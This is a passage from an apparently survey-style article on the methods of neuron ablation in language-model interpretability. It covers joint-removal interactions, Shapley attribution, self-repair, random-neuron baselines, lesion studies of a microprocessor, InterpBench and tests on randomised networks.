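| Any one | 18.12 to 18.48 | 0.011 to 0.031 | 0.011 to 0.031 |
| Any two | 18.98 to 19.68 | 0.057 to 0.094 | 0.032 to 0.058 |
| Any three | 22.69 to 24.85 | 0.236 to 0.327 | 0.060 to 0.080 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 11.391 | 0.091 |

Removing two of the four neurons together does 1.6 to 1.8 times as much harm as the separate removals predict. This ratio rises to about 4 for three neurons and 126 for all four.

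Any one of the four neurons is enough to keep perplexity below 25, as we would expect if they back each other up. Qin and colleagues mention that the remaining neurons can partly compensate, which fits this result. The result fits less well with their suggestion that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on inputs from the others. If each neuron needed the others, removing one would disable the whole circuit, and the first removal would do most of the harm.

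### Dividing the harm among the neurons

The single-removal scores credit the four neurons with 0.091 nats in total, less than 1% of the harm from removing them all. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides the whole of the joint harm instead. Imagine removing the neurons in some order and recording how much harm each one adds when its turn comes. A neuron's Shapley value is the average of these additions over all possible orders. With $N$ for the full set of $n$ neurons and $D(T)$ for the harm from removing a subset $T$, the value for neuron $i$ is

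$$\phi_i = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[D(T\cup\{i\})-D(T)\big]$$

Qin and colleagues' perplexities are enough to calculate these values exactly. In the one-billion-parameter model, neuron 0 adds 0.031 nats if it goes first, 0.064 on average if it goes second, 0.227 if it goes third and 11.154 if it goes last. Each position is equally likely, so the neuron's Shapley value is the mean of the four numbers, 2.869.

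The next table also covers Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the researchers ran the same test on four other neurons. All values are in nats.

| Neuron | 1B, single removal | 1B, Shapley value | 3B, single removal | 3B, Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 2.869 | 0.015 | 2.429 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 2.850 | 0.015 | 2.655 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 2.849 | 0.005 | 2.598 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 2.822 | −0.002 | 2.583 |

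In the smaller model, the single-removal scores differ almost threefold, but the Shapley values differ by less than 2%. In the larger model, the two measures rank the neurons differently. Neuron 0 ties for the highest single-removal score but has the lowest Shapley value. Removing neuron 3 alone slightly improves the model's predictions, so its single-removal score would rank it last, yet the model collapses only if neuron 3 is removed along with the other three.

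Neither score shows how the neurons work together. In the smaller model, 10.63 of the 11.39 nats appear only when all four neurons are removed. The Shapley values are nearly equal largely because the formula always splits such a four-way interaction into equal quarters. The four neurons might each supply a copy of one signal, or each might supply a different part of a sum that must stay above some low threshold for later layers to work. Both arrangements could produce the same 16 perplexities and therefore the same scores. To distinguish them, researchers would have to trace how later layers use each neuron's output.

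### When effects add

The effects of several neurons add up, in every combination, exactly when the measure of performance is a constant plus a separate term for each neuron. With $s_i$ for the state of neuron $i$, either intact or removed, the condition is

$$L(s_1,\dots,s_n) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(s_i)$$

No term may depend on two neurons at once. For two neurons in the same MLP block, the interaction can be written as an integral over their activations:

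$$D(\{i,j\}) - D(\{i\}) - D(\{j\}) = \int_0^{m_i}\!\!\int_0^{m_j} \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a\,\partial b}\;db\,da$$

The mixed derivative measures how much changing one neuron alters the loss's sensitivity to the other. If it is zero throughout the range, changing both neurons changes the loss by exactly the sum of their separate effects, however large the activations are.

Language models meet this condition only in special cases. McGrath and colleagues point out that the logits are a linear function of the layers' outputs if the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed. Removing neurons from the last MLP block then has additive effects on the logits. Removing neurons from earlier blocks also changes what later blocks compute, and those changes aren't necessarily additive.

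Whether effects add also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose removing either of two neurons lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 1 nat, and removing both lowers it by 2. A starting probability of 0.90 then falls to 0.33 with one neuron removed and to 0.12 with both removed. The effects add in log-probability but not in probability, where removing both causes a drop of 0.78 and the two individual drops sum to 1.14.

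Interactions also make gradient scores unreliable once researchers switch off many neurons. Song, Yin and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, explain that deactivating a neuron changes the gradients of other neurons in its layer, and both the gradients and the outputs of neurons in later layers. They wanted to save computation by running only part of a model for each token. When they kept half of Llama-3-8B active and ranked its units by activation times gradient, its answers scored 4.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference answers. The full model scored 26.5. After they added a correction for dependence between layers, the score with half the model active rose to 24.5. For neuron $i$, the correction is

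$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|m_i|\,\sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial m_k}\right)^{2}}$$

where $F$ is the model's output and the sum covers all neurons in the layer. The square root is the same for every neuron in a layer, so within a layer the correction simply gives extra credit for large activations. Activation size alone gave a score of 13.6. Some of the improvement may therefore come from combining two imperfect scores rather than from correcting for interactions.

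### How much networks repair themselves

Researchers measure self-repair by comparing an ablation's total effect on the answer's logit with its direct effect, which is how much that logit would change if every later part of the network kept its original output. If a part directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts have made up for the other 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues compared these effects in every layer of a seven-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. They call this the Hydra effect. Later attention layers contributed more, and MLP blocks that normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token lowered it less. The response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the ablated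 layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of self-repair.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete on average but varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes more than made up for the lost effect. A few neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP block made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In a smaller model, different neurons helped on different tokens, and no neuron was among the ten most helpful for more than 16% of tokens.

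Some self-repair occurs without any other part of the network compensating for the ablated head. Ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up everything that remains, including other contributions to the correct answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Zeroing a head's output can change the scale more than replacing it with values from other texts, so the amount of self-repair depends partly on the ablation method.

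Larger models may repair themselves less. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied sentences in which a model must name the person who receives an object. They ablated attention heads that copy the right name, and divided the result into four parts:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution lost and $H$ is the harm that reaches the output. $R$ is the gain from heads that normally suppress the correct name and now suppress it less. $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the network made up for 0.97 logits of the lost contribution, of which 0.32 came from reduced suppression and 0.51 from the other heads and MLP blocks.

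They then compared how six Pythia models, trained on the same data in the same order, responded to a direct loss of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55 logits, ending slightly better than before, while the 12-billion-parameter model ended about 0.38 logits worse. Much of the difference comes from suppression, which lowers the correct name's advantage by about 1.1 logits in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one. These results cover one narrow task, so they don't show that larger models have less redundancy in general.

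### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that "self-repair" reflects later units that were already opposing the ablated part, rather than a backup that takes over after the damage. For example, suppose an early neuron adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early neuron also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, which was the early neuron's net contribution all along.

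To test this account, Ahmad and colleagues had four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the difference between the two answers. The researchers moved these core neurons' activations in steps from their values for a true statement to those for a matching false one, or the other way round. With $\lambda$ for the strength of the core signal, from 1 (original) to −1 (reversed), they described the contribution of a later unit $r$ as a straight line:

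$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, which opposes the core signal in proportion to that signal's strength. Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths left out of the fit, whereas a unit that switches on only after damage should have produced a bend. However, the researchers had picked units whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the sample was not random.

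A small total effect understates what a neuron does in the intact network if the later unit is a backup, but it correctly gives the neuron's net contribution if the later unit is a counterweight. Researchers can tell the two apart by removing only the later unit, which changes nothing if it is an idle backup and strengthens the answer if it is a counterweight.

### What self-repair does to a random baseline

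Removing random neurons may do little harm because the neurons are idle, or because the rest of the network compensates for their loss. A random-neuron baseline measures only the total effect, so it can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose a chosen set and a random set each directly contribute one logit of support for the right answer. If the network makes up for 70% of the loss from the random set and none of the loss from the chosen set, the measured harm is 0.3 logits for the random set and 1.0 for the chosen set. The chosen neurons look more than three times as important, although both sets contributed equally. If the network compensates more for the loss of the chosen set, the comparison will understate that set's contribution.

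Repair also has a limit. In GPT-2 XL, the suppressing heads lower the right name's advantage by 0.41 logits in total, and ablating ten copying heads reduces that suppression by 0.32, leaving only 0.09. If removing random neurons triggers the same kind of repair, a baseline could stay flat for small sets of neurons and fall steeply for larger ones. The flat part would then show how much damage the network can compensate for, not how many neurons it doesn't use.

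Measuring the direct effect of each random set would help separate the two explanations. If a set had a large direct effect but removing it did little harm, that would point to compensation. The studies above measured self-repair after ablating heads, layers or core neurons, so they don't show how much of the tolerance for random neuron removal self-repair explains. Early layers influence the answer mainly through later layers, so this test works poorly on them. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones.

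### Several sets that pass the same test

When a chosen set of neurons changes a model's answer and a random set doesn't, other sets may still work just as well. The AI company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

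Yavuz gave three models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. A model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). Yavuz counted the answer as flipped if the model then gave "Simba" a higher logit than "Scar". As a control, Yavuz did the same to 12 random neurons, with the same number in each layer as the selected ones.

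| Model | Flipped, chosen neurons | Flipped, random neurons | Smallest subset that flips an answer | Questions with two separate flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

The last two columns cover only questions that the full group flips. For most of these questions in Llama and Gemma, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. A set that passes the test can therefore change the answer, but it may not be the only set that can. Yavuz also cites earlier work by Méloux and colleagues, who listed every candidate explanation of small networks trained on toy tasks and found that several usually fit.

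Separate subsets were also more common when the right answer had a smaller lead. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where it led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

Yavuz drew only one random set per question. There were no flips in the 32 sets, but the true flip rate could still be as high as about 9% (the upper end of a 95% interval, if the sets are independent). The controls show that the chosen groups are unusual, but they give little information about how much random sets vary on any one question.

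Few pairs of neurons interacted strongly. Yavuz counted an interaction only if it exceeded both 5% of the full group's effect and three times the measurement noise, and found 4 of 726 pairs in Qwen, 7 of 726 in Llama and 11 of 660 in Gemma. The noise was as high as 0.5 logits, so in the noisiest case the threshold was at least 1.5 logits, and many moderate interactions could have gone uncounted. On average, subsets had about 80% of the summed effects of their individual neurons, whereas Qin and colleagues' four neurons did far more harm together than separately. The difference may come from how the neurons were selected, since Yavuz favoured neurons with large individual effects, which tends to exclude those that matter only in combination.

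The chosen groups worked on rephrased versions of the same question but had much weaker effects on other questions, which suggests an imperfect link to the content. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from an unrelated two-step question also typically removed about 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead, so part of the effect is disruption rather than a specific push toward "Simba".

A separate experiment, on capital cities in Qwen3-0.6B, shows that a random control reveals little about what information neurons carry. Zeroing 12 chosen neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random ones had almost no effect. The chosen neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive and carried over to new questions. Yet replacing their activations with values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. Like massive activations, these neurons supply a nearly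 constant value that shows no sign of carrying information about a particular city.

### Searching for a set that works

A search over many ablations can produce almost any result with very few neurons, because it can remove neurons that matter but whose effects happen to cancel out. The few remaining neurons then seem to produce the result on their own.

Suppose an output is the sum of 40 contributions, drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. There are 658,008 ways to keep five of them and remove the other 35. On average, about 89 of these leave the output within 0.001 of its original value, even though the five kept contributions have no special role, because the 35 removed contributions nearly sum to zero.

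A random baseline doesn't reveal the problem. Keeping five random contributions would preserve the output this closely only about once in 7,400 tries, so the searched set would look far better than chance. A fairer control would run the same search, with the same number of attempts, on a network or task where no special set should exist.

The objection is weaker when a search can try only a few combinations. Qin and colleagues followed a fixed ranking, so they tried only four sets in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct before finding the critical one, too few for a lucky combination to be a likely explanation.

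For searches with more freedom, one reply is to let the researcher choose only which neurons to keep. A second search then looks for the subset of the other neurons whose removal raises the loss most. In the example, it could remove only the positive contributions among the 35, which would shift the output by about 14, and the five kept contributions would fail the test. A set that is really sufficient should work whichever other neurons are present. A milder version of the test removes random subsets of the others.

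The second search also needs limits. Without them, it could break a set that does carry out the task by exploiting accidental noise in each input. One way to limit it is to require the same removals for every input in a batch. The test can still be too strict, because a set can fail when removals stop many small contributions from cancelling out. For example, ten thousand contributions with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically add up to about 1 in size, but removing only the positive ones shifts the output by about 40.

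## Tests on systems whose workings are known and on untrained networks

A random-neuron baseline can show that a chosen set of neurons is unusual, but not that the researcher's explanation of those neurons is correct. To check the method, researchers can apply it to a system they understand and see whether it gives the right answer. They can also test whether it still gives an answer on an untrained network, which has learned nothing.

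### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers know what every part of the chip does, and a simulator reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors.

They lesioned one transistor at a time by holding its input high, which kept it permanently on. Then they started one of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall) and counted the game as lost if the system failed to draw its first frame. Lesions to 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, lesions to 200 stopped two, and lesions to 186 stopped only one. The other 1,565 lesions had no effect. These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.

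A researcher who knew only these results might conclude, on seemingly strong evidence, that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors". By these counts, lesioning a random transistor stops a given game about half the time, whereas lesioning one of the 186 always stops its own game and never the other two. As a group, these transistors would beat a random baseline, and transistors for two different games would pass the two-by-two test of specificity. The simulator is also deterministic, so repeating the experiment would give the same result.

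The conclusion would still be wrong, because the transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Suppose only Donkey Kong needs a certain circuit to start. Lesioning it stops only Donkey Kong, but if the researchers added a fourth game that also needs it, the "Donkey Kong transistors" would become transistors for two games. The lesion result holds for the three games tested but doesn't show what the transistors do.

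Recording transistor activity was no more informative than lesioning transistors. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five examples that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. They suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip ran code that repeated a single operation, because a failure could then be linked to that operation rather than to a whole game.

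### How far the chip resembles a trained network

Jonas and Kording urge caution in generalising from chips to brains, because each unit in a brain has far more inputs and other regions can take over from damaged ones. They also argue that many of the differences make the chip easier to study, since it has only one type of transistor, behaves deterministically and allows any experiment. They see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

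The analogy with trained networks is weak in another way, because the games are programs stored outside the processor, so no transistor could hold knowledge of Donkey Kong. A network's weights hold everything it learned in training, so it could have a neuron that serves only one language, for example. The chip experiment shows that a selective lesion effect isn't enough to identify a dedicated part, but leaves open whether networks have such parts.

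The chip is also far more vulnerable to random damage than a language model. If lesions never offset one another, a given game would survive ten random lesions only about once in a thousand tries, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 90 random neurons with hardly any effect. But the mistake about Donkey Kong doesn't depend on this fragility. Language models also seem to reuse general operations, such as copying, in many tasks. If only one test in an experiment needs a certain operation, the neurons that perform it will seem specific to that test's subject.

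### Lesioning every neuron in a layer

In small networks, researchers can measure the effect of removing each neuron and use the results to check importance metrics. In *Shannon observables* (2025), Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Three of each network's hidden layers had five neurons apiece. The researchers zeroed these neurons one at a time, for a total of 150 lesions.

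They compared the loss of accuracy with several standard metrics and with a measure of their own, vulnerability. With $X$ for the activations of a whole layer, $X_{-i}$ for those of every neuron but $i$, and $Y$ for the correct digit, vulnerability is

$$v_i = \frac{I(X_i;Y\mid X_{-i})}{I(X;Y)}$$

The denominator is the information the layer carries about the digit, and the numerator is the part of that information available only with neuron $i$. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with the measured damage, where 1 means that the metric puts the neurons in the same order as the damage does.

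| Metric | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Norm of incoming weights | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Norm of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 | −0.40 |
| Spread of activations | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Mean activation size | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Activation times gradient | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

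Only vulnerability had a significant correlation in every layer. The gradient score had a weak positive correlation within each layer but a negative one when Gutknecht and colleagues pooled the layers. Amjad and colleagues found the same kind of reversal. Activation size may have done badly because the neurons in these particular networks were close to their maximum or minimum output on almost every image.

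Vulnerability doesn't fully predict the damage, because the later layers keep their old weights when a neuron disappears. Gutknecht and colleagues divide the rise in loss into two parts:

$$\Delta L_i = v_i\,I(X;Y) + M_i$$

The first term is the information lost. The second, $M_i$, is the extra error caused by later layers that aren't adapted to the altered activations. A neuron whose information is also available elsewhere has a vulnerability of zero, but removing it can still increase the error through $M_i$. Li and Janson's distinction between deleted information and spoofing is similar.

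Dropout greatly reduced the damage in these networks, though it had specifically trained them to cope with losing a single neuron. When the researchers silenced one random neuron of a layer at every training step, a later lesion in that layer reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in ordinary networks.

It is unclear whether vulnerability would help in large models. In an image-compressing network with up to 2,048 activations per layer, vulnerability was practically zero in every layer, so it couldn't rank the neurons. Like ablating neurons one at a time, it also misses neurons that matter only in combination.

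An older study of the same digits, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), removed single units and pairs of units from a shallow network. Some units mattered for most digits and others only for particular ones, and some removals improved recognition of one digit but lowered overall accuracy. The study also found that the distribution of a unit's incoming weights indicates its importance. Gutknecht and colleagues' inconsistent results for the norm of those weights suggest that this may not hold in deeper networks, although a norm captures only one aspect of a distribution.

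Lesioning every neuron, one at a time, shows which single removal does the most harm. The results can show that a metric ranks neurons wrongly, but a metric could match them perfectly without explaining how the network recognises a digit. Jonas and Kording used the same method on every transistor in a simulated microprocessor.

### Transformers with a known algorithm

To test explanations as well as rankings, researchers need a network whose algorithm they already know. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into transformer weights, so its users know which parts of the network perform which step. However, these weights look unlike those of a trained network, and a method might succeed or fail on them for that reason.

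*InterpBench* (2024) addresses this problem with 86 small "semi-synthetic" transformers, most of them based on circuits from Tracr. Training pushes each model to carry out its algorithm in assigned components. If researchers replace a component's activation with its value from another input, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. Training also penalises any influence from components outside the circuit. An earlier method without this penalty failed to produce models that implemented the circuits correctly.

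Researchers can then count how many of the true components a method finds and how many false ones it adds. ACDC removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. It identified the circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the network to learn what to keep. On the benchmark, there was no statistically significant difference between ACDC and a method that needs much less computation because it estimates each connection's effect from gradients averaged over several steps. Gradient-based scores can thus work well in some networks, despite their failures in large ablations.

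Each model in *InterpBench* is very small and performs only one algorithm, while a language model handles many tasks with the same components. The paper argues that a method that fails on these small models won't give faithful results on large ones. Success is weaker evidence that a method will work on large models, because finding the only circuit in a small network is easier than separating one circuit from many that overlap. Networks trained in the usual way would be more realistic, but researchers couldn't be sure which algorithm the networks had learned.

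Researchers could use the same models to test random baselines. They could replace some of the true components with false ones and check how often ablating the mixed set still does more harm than ablating random sets. If a set with only half of the right components nearly always passed, beating the baseline would be weak evidence that a set is correct.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

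*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment by Bennett and colleagues. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to emotion. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance.

The paper collects similar results from AI research. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter to a model, can look plausible even after researchers have randomised the model's weights. Probes recover information from random networks, and sparse autoencoders find features in them that seem meaningful. Causal methods, such as searching for circuits and trying to match a network to a simpler algorithm, have also produced explanations of random networks.

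A random-neuron baseline can't detect this problem, because its neurons come from the same trained network as the chosen set. Other comparisons replace different parts of the experiment.

| Comparison | What it replaces | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | The chosen neurons | The chosen set is unusual in this network |
| Random weights throughout | Everything the network learned | The finding depends on training |
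| Random layers, trained embeddings | Everything learned after the input vectors | The layers add something to the input |
| Partly trained network | The later part of training | The finding emerged during that part |
| Shuffled labels | The link between examples and labels | The method isn't only fitting noise |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a formal test that repeats the whole analysis, including any search or ranking, on many randomised networks. The p-value has the same formula as for random sets of neurons, but it counts the randomised networks whose own explanations fit them at least as well as the original explanation fits the trained network. A method flexible enough to find a good fit in almost any network will also find one in the randomised networks, so its result on the trained network will not look significant.

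The paper applies the test to probes. In an earlier version of one experiment, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive from each layer of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but none differed significantly from probes on the same layer of 20 randomised networks. With 20 networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, so the result loses significance if even one random network matches the trained one. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, so the result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. For parts of speech, probes on the middle layers remained significantly better than those on random networks.

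Another experiment used the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, explained about 45% of the variance. After passing through randomised layers, they explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers explained significantly more, so the layers did add usable information about location, but a comparison with guessing would also have attributed to them the information already in the embeddings.

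### Objections and limits

Unlike the dead salmon in the fMRI study, a random network still computes something. Its layers preserve much of their input, so a probe that finds sentiment there may be detecting real information. Similarly, if zeroing a neuron changes the network's output, the neuron did cause that change. But neither result shows that training created the information or gave the neuron its role.

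An untrained language model already performs at chance, so its accuracy can't show whether removing neurons does any harm. Researchers could instead compare how much the output changes when they remove top-ranked neurons and when they remove random ones. An importance metric would probably still find neurons with larger effects than average, since a network can be more sensitive to some directions than others without any training. If the gap between top-ranked and random neurons were as large as in the trained model, the trained model's gap would be poor evidence that training had created specialised neurons.

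*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses several objections to its proposals. One is that researchers need better methods rather than more statistics. The paper argues in reply that many improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical. It accepts that formal tests don't suit exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. It also calls the comparison with random networks a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of a trained network can all pass.

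The paper illustrates this with a tiny network. An input $X$ is either 0 or 1, two neurons $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Keeping either neuron and zeroing the other preserves the output for every input, so a sufficiency test accepts $A$ alone, $B$ alone, or both together as the circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but doesn't decide between $A$ and $B$, which are interchangeable.

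Researchers can settle the matter with a further intervention, setting $A$ to 1 while the input is 0. The real network then outputs 1, but the explanation that only $B$ matters predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting $B$ to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that only $A$ matters. Only the circuit with both neurons predicts every result. In this example, researchers know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations, but finding such interventions in a large network, where backup routes may operate only on some inputs, is still an open problem.
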